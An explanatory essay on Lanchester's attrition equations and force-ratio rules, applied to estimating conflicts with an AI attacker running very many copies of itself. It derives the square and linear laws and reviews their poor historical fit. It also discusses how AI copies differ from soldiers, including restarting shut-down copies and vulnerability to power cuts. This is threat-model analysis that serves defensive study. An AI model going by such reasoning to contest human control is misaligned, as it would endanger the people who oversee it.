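# Lanchester models and force-ratio rules applied to attackers made of many AI copies

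## What attrition models and force ratios measure

Lanchester's laws are equations for estimating who wins a fight from the size of each side and the rate at which each side's soldiers, ships or aircraft destroy the enemy's. Military analysts have used them for about a century, alongside older rules of thumb about how far an attacker must outnumber a defender. Both tools are relevant to the newer question of whether numbers would decide a conflict with an AI system that can run a million copies of itself. The number of copies would largely determine the outcome of some conflicts, but in others a million copies might achieve little more than a hundred, depending on how the two sides harm each other. Much of the equations' value is that analysts have to specify how that harm occurs before they can use them.

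### What goes in and what comes out

In an attrition model, the rates at which the two sides destroy each other's units determine the outcome of the conflict. The inputs are the number of units on each side and their effectiveness. A unit may be a soldier, a gun battery, a battleship or an aeroplane, and its effectiveness is the rate at which it destroys enemy units, written α for the attacker and β for the defender. The model calculates which side wins, how many units survive and how long the fight lasts.

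Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, worked through a fight between 1,000 men and 500, all equally good shots and in range of one another. The larger force wipes out the smaller and loses only about 134 men. If each man puts one enemy out of action every ten hours on average, the battle lasts about five and a half hours by the same equations. Doubling everybody's rate halves the duration but doesn't change the winner or the number of survivors, which depend on the ratio of the two sides' rates, α and β, rather than their size. So an AI that speeds up attack and defence equally would shorten this kind of fight without changing who wins.

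Unit effectiveness depends on the target as well as the attacker. *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes attrition rates as reflecting both the lethality of the shooters and the vulnerability of their targets. The same riflemen have a lower α against men in trenches than against men in a field, so an α measured against one opponent is a poor guide to its value against another.

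Lanchester thought he could measure the effectiveness of weapons numerically, since anyone can count the hits from a machine gun and from a rifle. He left out training and morale because he thought they couldn't be measured this way, just as nobody can judge the quality of a wine by weighing it. To critics who thought it ridiculous to calculate anything about war, he replied that they already did so whenever they compared the number of ships in two fleets. His reply justifies preferring a better formula to a headcount, but it doesn't establish that his formula is better.

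In a Lanchester model, the choice of unit generally doesn't change the course of the battle. Suppose an analyst counts sections of ten soldiers instead of individual soldiers. The side now has a tenth as many units, but each one destroys the enemy ten times as fast and takes ten times as long to destroy. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that these changes cancel. The exception is a group whose combined effectiveness exceeds the sum of its members' individual effectiveness, such as men in a cluster guarding each other's backs.

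### Where the equations came from

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer with a long-standing interest in flight, wanted to explain why massing forces in one place gives an advantage. He published his argument in the journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914, with the best-known result appearing on 2 October, and reprinted it as a book in 1916. In a line of swordsmen, each man faces roughly one opponent, however many comrades stand behind him. Riflemen can all fire at the same few targets, so the smaller side takes more fire per man than it can return, and its position gets worse with every man it loses. Lanchester expected the effect to be especially strong in the air, where aircraft can attack from above and below as well as from every side.

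In Russia, M. Osipov reached the same equations in 1915 and published them in five articles in a military journal. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, who translated the articles as *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1995), believe he worked independently. They could find out almost nothing about him, not even his full first name. Two American naval officers had already worked out part of the mathematics. Jehu Chase wrote a staff paper in 1902 that remained secret until 1972, and Bradley Fiske published a version in 1905 that proceeds in discrete steps. That four people reached much the same mathematics within about a dozen years suggests that it follows readily from the assumptions. Of the four, only Osipov tried systematically to find out from historical records whether real battles satisfy those assumptions.

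*An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019), a monograph by a US Army major, reports that nearly all military simulations up to at least the 1990s relied on some variant of the Lanchester equations, despite evidence from past battles that they fit badly. Theorists are still extending them. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) treats them as the equivalent of Newton's second law for combat, and *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) builds on the version for direct fire. The equations may have lasted partly because, as MacKay explains, people who teach tactics value the model for making students think about the conditions under which a fight takes place. That use is more modest than prediction and probably safer where AI is concerned.

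### Force ratios

A force ratio is the attacker's strength divided by the defender's. It is cruder than an attrition model because it doesn't include loss rates or time. Planners compare the ratio with a threshold, most often three to one. Under this three-to-one rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to succeed. Force ratios are still in use, and Red Diamond (2025), a publication of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, describes how Russian planners use past wars to work out what different ratios imply, under the name "correlation of forces and means".

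Force ratios are hard to interpret because "strength" can mean different things. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), from an American organisation that studies combat records, criticises the Army's planning manual for giving a table of minimum ratios without saying whether to count troops or weapons. In a training example, Marine Corps University's *4-19 RCPA Example*, the planner multiplies the number of units by their current strength and then by a score for combat potential. The score is 370 for a Marine Expeditionary Brigade and 745 for a Libyan infantry brigade in armoured vehicles. Christian recounts that American commanders in Vietnam used a similar method in 1965, rating an Army battalion as equal to two enemy battalions and a Marine battalion as equal to three, so that 17 arriving battalions counted as 38.

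Scores like these may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the final ratio can't tell how much of it is headcount and how much is judgement. They also cause errors when an analyst enters them in an attrition model. MacKay gives the example of counting 1,000 troops and 20 tanks as 1,600 "units" by weighting each tank at 30. He rejects the method because the whole purpose of Lanchester's equations is to keep numbers and effectiveness separate. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with AI by deciding that one copy is worth ten human hackers and then entering ten units for each copy, which treats a guess about effectiveness as a count of attackers.

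A force ratio also depends on where it is measured. If a defender spreads 1,000 soldiers evenly over ten sectors, 100 in each, and an attacker has 1,500, the ratio over the whole front is 1.5 to 1. If the attacker leaves 50 soldiers opposite each of eight sectors, 1,100 remain for the other two, where the ratio is 5.5 to 1. Davis analysed this situation and concluded that if an attacker needs 3 to 1 to break even within a sector, the break-even ratio for the whole theatre is typically closer to 1.5 to 1. The advantage of concentrating forces shrinks if the fighting lasts long enough for the defender to bring up reserves and shift troops from the quiet sectors.

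Claims about AI force ratios often don't say where the ratio applies. A country could face an average of ten AI copies per human defender while a single company faces thousands per defender, or while the target that matters faces none.

### The AI copy as a unit

An AI copy is one running instance of an AI model, together with the computing power needed to run it. The model itself is a file of numbers that training produces, and it does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips.

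Including computing power in the definition helps avoid an error found in Lanchester's own book. General David Henderson, who wrote the preface, praised the work on concentration but objected to a passage that compared one aeroplane with one cavalry trooper. He pointed out that an aeroplane needs about twelve officers and men and costs more than twenty horses. A copy likewise needs chips, electricity and people to keep the machines running, and an estimate that omits them will overstate the force its owner can use. The number of copies that could run at once therefore depends largely on hardware.

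An army takes months to train a recruit, whereas a new copy starts fully trained. Every copy of a model has the same skills and blind spots, and the shared skills make α unusually uniform across the force.

Losses also work differently. A dead soldier is gone for good, but an attacker can restart a copy that the defender has shut down, as long as the file and a free machine remain. Lanchester's basic equations assume that neither force receives reinforcements, a restriction that *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* states explicitly. When copies can be restarted, an analyst should track the supply of machines on which the attacker can still run them, because that is what runs down. Dependence on hardware also makes the attacker vulnerable in a way that no army of comparable size is, since cutting the power to a large data centre stops every copy in it at once.

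Finally, a copy has no body, so it can't carry a rifle or hold a bridge itself. It acts through computer networks, through robots or by influencing people. Its α for physical destruction is zero until it controls a machine that can do damage. In a model of a physical fight, a million copies with a thousand drones are therefore closer to a thousand units than to a million.

### The four attrition conditions

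*De Physica Belli* (Fowler 1995), an introduction to attrition theory by a physicist at the US Army Missile Command, deals mainly with the tactical level of formal war, where both sides have trained troops under a chain of command. It excludes riots and terrorism. Much of what people worry about from AI (break-ins to computer systems, propaganda, quiet sabotage) is further from formal war than a riot is, so we can't assume an attrition model applies. It applies only when four conditions hold.

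*The units are countable.* A teacher can count the children on each side of a snowball fight, but she can't count playground rumours the same way, because they merge, split and change as children pass them on.

Lanchester models assume that each unit adds its own destructive work, much as twenty people clearing a garden pull up about twice as many weeds as ten. The assumption fails when the same obstacle stops every unit. For example, twenty people who all hold the same wrong key get through a locked door no sooner than one. Lanchester restricted his result to fights in the open, where a large force can bring all its weapons to bear, and said that it doesn't cover a small force that has hidden or dug itself in. Copies of one AI model raise a further doubt, since their common training may lead them all to make the same mistake.

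*Attrition models treat losses as gradual.* The rate of loss can then be used to predict the course of a battle, much as a mechanic uses the rate of tread wear to predict when a tyre will need replacing. Tread wear doesn't predict a puncture, and attrition models don't cover a single blow that removes most of one side, such as a power failure at the data centre running most of the AI copies.

Attrition models assume that a side loses when it runs out of units, but sides often lose battles with most of their units left. Osipov estimated from historical evidence that a side gives up the field after losing roughly 20% of its men, though his translators add that later research has discredited fixed thresholds of this kind. Christian describes a study by Janice Fain of land engagements in the Second World War, which found that casualties did not indicate success. Willpower and the other options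 open to a commander also affected when a force withdrew.

An estimate should be tested against the four conditions at every step. The analyst first chooses a law, which determines how much each additional unit adds to a force's strength, and checks that law against the records of real battles. The analyst then sets the force ratio the attacker would need and counts the force, either in copies or in the machines they control. The last step is to check whether the type of conflict (physical, cyber, influence or covert) meets the four conditions. Someone reviewing another person's estimate can save time by starting with this step, because the rest of the arithmetic is irrelevant if the conflict doesn't meet them.

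## Choosing between the square law and the linear law

Doubling an attacker's numbers doubles its strength under the linear law and quadruples it under the square law. Each law follows from a pair of equations for how fast the two sides lose units, and the two pairs differ in what those losses depend on. The difference between the laws' estimates grows as the sides become more unequal in number, so the choice of law matters more for an attacker with a million copies than it did for the armies Lanchester considered.

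### Deriving the square law

Call the number of attackers still fighting A and the number of defenders D. Suppose that every unit can fire on the enemy throughout the battle and turns to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. Each defender then destroys β attackers an hour and each attacker destroys α defenders an hour, which gives

dA/dt = −βD

dD/dt = −αA

where dA/dt and dD/dt are the rates at which the two numbers change. The attacker's own numbers don't appear in the equation for its losses. A force of 500 defenders destroys as many attackers an hour whether it is firing at 1,000 of them or at 5,000.

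*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes on the mathematics of fighting, restates this as the risk to an individual. An attacker's chance of being lost in an hour is β × D/A, so it falls as more attackers join and the enemy's fire is spread among them. Extra units therefore both add fire and make every unit last longer, and multiplying these two effects gives the square.

To find the winner, multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βD. Both right-hand sides become −αβAD, so the left-hand sides must be equal as well:

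αA × dA/dt = βD × dD/dt

The left-hand side is half the rate at which αA² changes, and the right-hand side is half the rate at which βD² changes. Since the two quantities always fall by the same amount, the difference between them keeps its starting value:

αA² − βD² = αA₀² − βD₀²

Here A₀ and D₀ are the numbers at the start. If the right-hand side is positive, A can't reach zero, because the left-hand side would be negative. The defender must run out of units first, and setting D to zero gives the number of surviving attackers, √(A₀² − (β/α)D₀²). If the right-hand side is negative, the defender wins with √(D₀² − (α/β)A₀²) units left. If it is zero, the two sides shrink together indefinitely. Lanchester pointed out that this balance is unstable, because any advantage one side gains tends to grow. He also warned that the equations describe averages and become unreliable when only a few units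 remain.

Few forces fight to the last unit. Taylor and Brown, in *Numerical Determination of the Parity-Condition Parameter for Lanchester-Type Equations of Modern Warfare*, give the condition for a battle that ends when one side has shrunk to some fraction of its starting strength. If the attacker gives up at a fraction f and the defender at a fraction g, the attacker wins when

αA₀²(1 − f²) > βD₀²(1 − g²)

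When both sides withdraw after losing the same fraction of their force, the winner is the same as in a fight to the finish. Different stopping points can change the result considerably. If 1,000 defenders withdraw after losing 20% of their number, an attacker willing to lose all its machines can win with just over 600 of them, each as effective as a defender, although it loses nearly all of them to inflict 200 losses. An estimate that leaves out stopping points could therefore understate what a force of expendable machines can do.

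### Deriving the linear law

The linear law comes from two quite different kinds of fighting. In one-to-one combat, the number of duels under way at any moment equals the size of the smaller side, and everyone else waits for a place. Call that number S. The attacker loses βS units an hour and the defender loses αS. Multiplying the attacker's losses by α and the defender's by β gives αβS both times, so αA and βD fall by the same amount and

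αA − βD = αA₀ − βD₀

In the second kind, each side fires into an area where it knows the enemy to be, without seeing individual targets. Fowler derives the loss rate from the geometry. A shell destroys whatever lies within a certain distance of where it lands, so the number of defenders it destroys depends on how densely they occupy the area. The defender's losses are proportional to the number of shells, and so to A, but also to the number of defenders there to be hit:

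dD/dt = −αAD

dA/dt = −βAD

Multiplying the first equation by β and the second by α again makes the right-hand sides equal, so αA − βD stays constant. Here α is the area one shell destroys, times the rate of fire, divided by the area the defenders occupy. In one of Fowler's examples, a shell clears one square kilometre, each gun fires five shells a minute, and the enemy occupies 100 square kilometres, so α is 0.05 per minute. If the defenders spread out over twice the area, α halves.

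In both cases the side with the larger product of numbers and unit effectiveness wins. A victorious attacker keeps A₀ − (β/α)D₀ units. Under area fire, an individual's risk depends only on how many guns are firing into the area, so comrades no longer protect one another. In the equations for area fire, the loser's numbers never reach exactly zero, because shells hit fewer and fewer targets as the force shrinks. An analyst who uses these equations to say when a battle ends therefore has to add a stopping point.

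### One fight under both laws

In Lanchester's example of 1,000 attackers against 500 defenders, with α equal to β, √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, attackers survive under the square law. Only 500 survive under the linear law, so the attacker loses nearly four times as many as under the square law.

The surviving attackers then meet a second group of 500 defenders. Under the square law, 866 attackers start this fight and √(866² − 500²), or about 707, survive it. If the two defending groups had combined, 1,000 would have met 1,000 and the result would have been a draw. Under the linear law, the 500 attackers left from the first fight also draw with the 500 fresh defenders, so the defenders lose nothing by fighting in two groups.

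In a larger example from Lanchester, an army of 50,000 can fight armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn on equal terms, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join first, their combined strength is nearly twice that of the 50,000. He also calculated that a navy forced to keep its battle fleet in two separate halves would need about 40% more ships to be as strong as a single fleet.

MacKay shows that under the square law, splitting a force into equal groups that the enemy fights one at a time divides its strength by the number of groups. If an attacker runs 10,000 AI copies over a month but the defender shuts each one down before the next starts, their combined strength is only that of 100 copies running together. The equations should therefore use the number of copies running at the same time, because a monthly total can greatly overstate the attacker's strength.

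Under the square law, attackers can also destroy fewer defenders if they spread their units over several targets at once. Suppose 500 attackers face two posts of 500 equally effective defenders. If they all attack one post, they can destroy its 500 defenders. If they send 250 to each, they destroy only about 134 in total, 67 at each post. Under the linear law, both plans destroy 500. Slavík and Švígler (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*. To inflict the greatest losses under the square law, a commander should send each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy there, except that one battlefield may receive a leftover force.

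### Trading quality for quantity

Under the square law, two sides are evenly matched when αA² = βD², so a side outnumbered three to one needs nine times the enemy's unit effectiveness to break even. With anything less, it loses if both sides fight to the end. Under the linear law, the sides are evenly matched when αA = βD, so the outnumbered side needs only three times the enemy's unit effectiveness.

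Lanchester uses machine guns to explain why, under the square law, it takes a large gain in individual effectiveness to make up for smaller numbers. If a machine gunner does damage at sixteen times a rifleman's rate, it takes 250 machine gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so that dividing by sixteen would suggest. The enemy directs at each of the 250 the fire that it would have spread over four riflemen. Each gunner therefore lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman and, at sixteen times the rate, does the work of four.

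Some forces mix strong and weak units, as an attacker might by running a few copies of an expensive model alongside many copies of a cheap one. Lanchester proposed calculating such a force's strength by adding up the square roots of its units' effectiveness and squaring the total. MacKay shows that if the enemy fires at both types in proportion to their numbers, the correct method is instead to square the number of units and multiply by their average effectiveness. For 100 units of effectiveness 1 and 100 of effectiveness 9, Lanchester's rule gives a strength of 160,000 and MacKay's gives 200,000.

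### The general form

Analysts who don't want to commit themselves to either law can put adjustable exponents in the equations. MacKay describes a version by Bracken, which in the notation used here is

dA/dt = −βD^p A^q

dD/dt = −αA^p D^q

The exponent p sets how fast a side's losses rise with the enemy's numbers, and q how fast they rise with its own. The quantity that stays constant is αA^m − βD^m, where m = 1 + p − q. Setting p to 1 and q to 0 makes m equal to 2, which is the square law. Setting both to 1 makes m equal to 1, which is the linear law. (MacKay's text prints 0 for this second case, but his own formula gives 1.)

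| Exponent m | Survivors when 1,000 meet 500 | Effectiveness needed when outnumbered three to one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 866 | 9 times |
| 1.5 | 748 | 5.2 times |
| 1 (linear law) | 500 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 86 | 1.7 times |

Osipov considered an exponent of 1.5. When the exponent is below 1, unit effectiveness matters more than numbers. This happens when a side's losses rise faster with its own size than with the enemy's.

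Comparing two estimates requires checking their notation first. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) swaps p and q, so that p = 0 and q = 1 give the square law.

Slavík and Švígler use a broader form with four exponents, which lets the two sides follow different rules. In this form, (α/m)A^m − (β/n)D^n stays constant, where m is the attacker's exponent and n is the defender's. Suppose 1,000 attackers must pass through a gap where only 50 can fight at a time, while all 500 defenders can fire at those 50. The attacker's exponent is then 1 and the defender's is 2. If the units are equally effective, the defenders win with about 387 of their 500 left. Under the linear law, the attackers would have won comfortably, so that law isn't a safe worst case for an attacker whose units have to queue.

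The general form's main weakness is its flexibility. Each of the two original laws describes a recognisable way of fighting, but an exponent of 1.4 may describe only the data it was fitted to, and fits to battle records have produced a wide range of values. Simulation doesn't remove this problem. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated battles between drone swarms and found simple power laws linking the number of drones to weapon range and rate of fire, but the exponents would have been hard to guess from the drones' rules of behaviour. Choosing 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws is therefore still a guess about how the fight works.

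### Questions that pick the law

The choice depends mostly on whether each unit keeps destroying enemies at the same rate when fewer of them are left. The square law is the better starting point if the rate stays constant, and the linear law is better if the rate falls in proportion to the number of targets left or if units fight one-on-one. Four questions help determine which case applies.

1. **Can every unit engage at once?** The square law needs every unit to be within reach of the enemy from the start. Units still travelling don't count towards A until they arrive. Lanchester thought that naval battles came close to the ideal, because guns with a range of four or five miles allowed a whole fleet to fire on a single ship.

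2. **Is the fire aimed?** Aimed fire means knowing where individual targets are and seeing when one is out of action, so that no one wastes shots on it. Firing into an area usually gives the linear law, but Taylor and Brown note an exception. If the defenders close up as they take losses, so that they remain equally dense over a shrinking area, each shell hits as many of them as before and the square law returns.

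3. **Does finding targets take longer as they thin out?** Fowler splits the time needed to destroy a target into searching and killing. Suppose a search takes one minute while 1,000 defenders remain. It takes ten minutes when 100 remain and 100 minutes when ten do. If killing takes another 30 minutes, the total rises only from 31 minutes to 40 over the first 900 losses, and the square law is a fair approximation. After that, searching takes up most of the time and the fight drifts towards the linear law. If killing takes a second, the linear law is closer from the beginning. So an AI that made weapons much quicker to aim and fire, without making targets any easier to find, could move a fight from the square law towards the linear one.

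4. **Does space limit how many can fight?** A mountain pass, a doorway or a crowded radio channel can hold most of a large force out of the fight. If it limits both sides equally, the result is close to one-to-one combat. If it limits only the attacker, the attacker does worse than that, as in the example of the gap. The military analyst Joshua Epstein, whose objections *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* summarises, complained that neither law includes crowding. Under the square law, the rate at which a side trades its losses for the enemy's improves in step with the force ratio, however many units are already in the way. That is hard to believe at 100 to 1.

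The answers may differ for the two sides. A hidden force can aim at an enemy that has to fire back blindly, as in Deitchman's ambush model. The answers may also rule out both laws. For example, missiles that arrive in a single burst call for a salvo model, which calculates losses volley by volley instead of as a steady stream.

The square law can fail when numbers are very unequal, even if everyone is aiming. MacKay considers a few highly effective units fighting a great many weak ones. The few have targets everywhere, while most of the many aren't in a position to fire. Suppose 1,000 attackers face 100 defenders who are each 50 times as effective. Under the square law, the attackers win, with a fighting strength of 1,000,000 against 500,000. In MacKay's version, only about 82 attackers are left by the time they have destroyed half the defenders. He cautions that his equations cover just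 the early part of such a battle, but at that point the 50 surviving defenders would win under either law. A swarm of cheap machines attacking a few very capable defences might lose in the same way.

Each side also has some influence over which law applies. The larger force gains from open ground and close range, where it can concentrate its fire, and the smaller one gains from keeping its distance or breaking the fight into duels. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* cites Franks and Partridge's comparison of two kinds of ant. Army ants overwhelm a nest by attacking it together. Slave-making ants, which are usually outnumbered on their raids, release chemicals that disrupt the defenders' massed response and break the battle into duels. A defender facing far more copies than it has people would also want to break up the fight, and an estimate should allow for the attempt.

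### How a wrong choice shows

The choice between the laws is most clearly a problem when it changes the predicted winner. Lanchester imagined 100 men with machine guns, each worth sixteen riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the linear law predicts that the machine gunners wipe out the riflemen and have 25 men left. At close range, with everyone aiming, the square law predicts that the riflemen wipe out the machine gunners and have about 1,131 men left. He concluded that the riflemen should close in even if they lost half their force doing so, since the remaining 600 would still be the stronger side.

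A reviewer can check whether the choice of law decides the outcome without solving any equations. Let N be the number of attackers per defender, and suppose each defender is more effective than each attacker. If the defender's advantage in effectiveness is less than N, the attacker wins under both laws. If it is more than N², the attacker loses under both. Between N and N², the attacker wins under the square law and loses under the linear law. At three to one, that range is 3 to 9, and a reasonably good measurement of effectiveness may fall outside it. At 100 to one, the range is 100 to 10,000, and a measurement of an untried AI system's effectiveness is unlikely to be precise enough to rule it out.

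When an estimate falls inside the band, reporting the results of both laws is better than picking one. Fowler notes that Soviet analysts sometimes seem to have run both laws and treated the answers as limits on the real outcome. This is sensible when both sides face the same restrictions, but a bottleneck on only one side can push the outcome outside those limits.

Some estimates name one law but use the other. An analyst might invoke the square law and then assume that each defender will stop five copies, however many attack. That assumption of a fixed exchange rate belongs to the linear law. Under the square law, the number of attackers lost per defender lost falls as the attacker's lead grows. In the fight between 1,000 attackers and 500 defenders, it starts at one attacker for every two defenders and keeps falling until the last defender is gone.

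A value of α estimated for one law can't be used in another. In the aimed-fire equations, α is the number of enemy units that one unit destroys per hour. In the area-fire equations, α is that number divided by the number of enemy units present. If an α of 2 from a test of aimed fire were used in the area-fire equations against 1,000 defenders, each attacker would destroy defenders at an initial rate of 2,000 an hour.

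Another useful test is to change an input that should affect the answer and see whether it does. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculates how many drones a defender needs to protect a valuable target from 50 attacking drones. A model in which losses don't affect how the swarms move gives 21. Two models that include this effect give about 52 and 65. In these calculations, the attackers' weapons had 10% more range than the defenders'. When the defenders had that advantage instead, the first model still gave 21.

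## How well Lanchester's laws fit recorded battles

An analyst can apply one of Lanchester's laws correctly and still get a wrong answer if real fights don't follow it. Checking this requires a daily record of strengths and losses, preferably for both sides, and few battles have one. Researchers have therefore developed the theory far more than they have tested it. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) refers to more than 700 theoretical developments of the equations over ninety years, and to numerous failed attempts to validate them for complex land battles. The square law fits the battle of Iwo Jima very well but has much less support from other battles.

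### How a test works

A test estimates the two exponents of the general form, p for the enemy's numbers and q for a side's own. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight-line relation:

log(attacker's daily losses) = log β + p log D + q log A

Researchers can then estimate β, p and q from the daily figures by ordinary regression, or by trying thousands of combinations and keeping the one whose predictions come closest to the record. A p near 1 with a q near 0 points to the square law, and values near 1 for both point to the linear law. Researchers also test a "logarithmic law", with p at 0 and q at 1, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as losses from disease or desertion would.

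The usual measure of fit is R². It is 1 if the model reproduces the record exactly and 0 if the model does no better than assuming the average loss every day. A negative value means the model does worse than that assumption.

### Iwo Jima

J. H. Engel published the first test with daily figures in 1954, using the battle of Iwo Jima. About 73,000 American troops landed there in February and March 1945, and nearly all of the about 21,500 Japanese defenders died. Engel had the American strength for every day but the Japanese strength only for the beginning and the end. He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths to get α, used the square law to estimate the missing Japanese figures, and then calculated β in the same way. The American strength he calculated for each day was close to the actual figure. *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's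 Law”* (1972) reports that revised data for the battle also fit closely.

*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) calculates an R² of 0.994 for Engel's model. When the exponents were allowed to vary, the best fit had p = 1.05 and q = 0, almost exactly the square law. Engel's coefficients imply that an American put a Japanese soldier out of action every 94 days on average (α = 0.0106), and a Japanese soldier put an American out of action every 18 days (β = 0.0544). The square law requires an attacker to outnumber defenders who are five times as effective by about 2.3 to 1 to break even, and the Americans landed 3.4 times as many troops as the Japanese had.

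The close fit does not settle which law applies. Stymfal got an R² of 0.90 from the linear law and 0.94 from the logarithmic law, and a wide range of other exponents scored above 0.99. He points out that without a daily record for the Japanese, a model can assume almost any pattern of Japanese losses between the first day and the last. His R² also compares total strengths instead of daily losses, and much of the change in American strength came from 19,000 reinforcements that he entered into every model. The choice of law still greatly affects the conclusions, because the best linear fit implies that the two sides' soldiers were almost equally effective.

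Iwo Jima also suits an attrition model unusually well. The defenders couldn't retreat, neither side switched between attack and defence, and the style of fighting hardly changed. Stymfal calls this type of battle extremely rare.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two later databases provided better data by recording both sides day by day. One, from 1989, covers the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, and the other, from 1996, covers two weeks of the battle of Kursk in July 1943.

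Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) combines each side's forces into a single number, counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. MacKay's objection to mixing numbers with effectiveness applies to this weighting. Bracken used ten of the campaign's 33 days, searched a grid of possible values and concluded that the linear law fitted best. One of his models, which included a factor for the advantage of attacking, gave p and q of exactly 1. Without that factor, the same forces gave 1.3 and 0.7, which is closer to the square law. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) uses the whole campaign, adds air sorties and finds that neither law fits.

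*Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) compared three ways of counting the troops at Kursk. The linear law's R² was 0.13 when all combat units were counted, 0.03 when only units in contact with the enemy were counted, and 0.55 when only units that were actually fighting were counted. With that last count, R² was 0.52 for the logarithmic law and 0.22 for the square law.

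The table shows how much the fitted exponents vary and the value of m that each pair implies (m is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law).

| Data | Fitted by | p | q | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American strength | Stymfal | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Ardennes, ten days, with attack factor | Bracken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ardennes, ten days, without it | Bracken | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Ardennes, whole campaign | Fricker | 0 | 3 | −2 |
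| Kursk, all units, regression | Turkes | 5.75 | 3.34 | 3.4 |
| Kursk, fighting units, Bracken's grid | Dinges | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Kursk, fighting units, regression | Dinges | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.1 |
| Kursk, fighting units, wider search | Dinges | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

The last three rows use data from the same fourteen days of one battle. At an m of 2.2, force size would matter slightly more than under the square law. At an m of 0 or below, the more effective side would eventually have the larger force, however outnumbered it was at the start.

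Part of the disagreement comes from the methods used. Regression on logarithms gives less weight to the days with the heaviest losses. Dinges illustrates this with the numbers 1, 10 and 100, whose average is 37, although averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 10. Bracken's grid search covers only a narrow range of parameter values, and the best fit for Kursk lay at the edge of that range, so a better fit may lie outside it.

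A deeper reason is that force sizes at Kursk hardly changed. Over the fourteen days, German strength across all combat units varied by about 4%, while daily German losses varied almost tenfold. No sensible exponent can make a 4% change in strength explain a tenfold change in losses, which may be why the regression on all units produced a p of 5.75. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many exponents explain the two battles about equally well, so small changes in method lead to very different "best" answers. None of the three laws fitted well or consistently better than the others.

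Commanders also choose how many troops to send, and if they send more where they expect heavy losses, a side's losses will rise with its own strength even if the enemy's fire causes all of them. Pincombe and colleagues found signs that commanders did this at Kursk, where the two sides' strengths tended to rise and fall together. When the Soviets had more troops relative to the Germans, they also took more losses relative to the Germans. The square law predicts the reverse. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that commanders' choices alone can explain this pattern of losses.

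Soviet losses correlated closely (0.89) with the tonnage of German small-arms ammunition multiplied by Soviet numbers. That looks like the linear law, except that from the fourth day on, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting. Troop counts were therefore a poor measure of shots fired, and a count of AI copies could mislead in the same way if many of them are idle.

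Splitting the battle into phases improves the fit, but the better fit is not evidence for Lanchester's laws. Lucas and Dinges, in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), divided Kursk into four phases, such as the attack on prepared defences and the withdrawal. Pincombe and colleagues report that R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. A model that used only the average loss in each phase also reached 0.8, so the improvement came from knowing the type of fighting, and the equations added nothing.

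### From one battle to the next

All these values come from fitting a model to a battle whose result is already known. A forecast needs α and β beforehand, and values from one battle don't seem to carry over to another. Turkes tried the Ardennes values on Kursk and found they didn't fit.

Coefficients fitted to earlier days of a battle may not even hold for the next day. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* includes a test in which the square law predicts each day's losses from those of earlier days. For the Americans at Iwo Jima, R² was between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on how many earlier days were used. For Kursk it was negative for both sides in every version, and as low as −10 for the Germans. A negative R² means that the law predicted daily losses worse than the average for the whole battle did. That comparison is a little harsh, because nobody would have known the average at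 the time, but a forecaster would still want a much better result.

Data from many battles, rather than a single campaign, haven't supported the square law either. The Dupuy Institute plotted force ratios against loss ratios for 628 data points and saw mostly noise. The relationship was also much the same for 1600–1900 as for 1904–1991, whereas Lanchester had thought that modern weapons would make numbers count for more. The plot shows that the force ratio alone is a poor guide to losses, but it could hide a real effect of numbers because it mixes good armies with bad ones and attacks on trenches with fights in the open.

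Analysts usually estimate α from field experiments or detailed simulations rather than from battles, because historical data are hard to get (Das, Sati and Gupta, 2026, *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation*). Estimates for AI attackers will also have to come from experiments or simulations, so an analyst should say which one was used and show how much the result changes when α is several times higher or lower.

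### Fights between animals

Biologists can stage fights between ants and vary the numbers on each side, which historians can't do with past battles such as Kursk. Worker ants of one species are also far more alike than soldiers are, so they are a better stand-in for copies of one AI model.

In *Lanchester's Attrition Models and Fights Among Social Animals* (2003), Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons doubted that the original equations would suit animals without changes. They expected each extra fighter to add less as a group grew, and thought that an animal's fighting ability should lower its own risk of death as well as raise its opponent's. In 2005, Adams and Nicola Plowes tested the square law by staging battles between groups of fire ants in different ratios and counting the dead. The losses showed that a group's strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, as under the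 linear law, and not with the square of its numbers.

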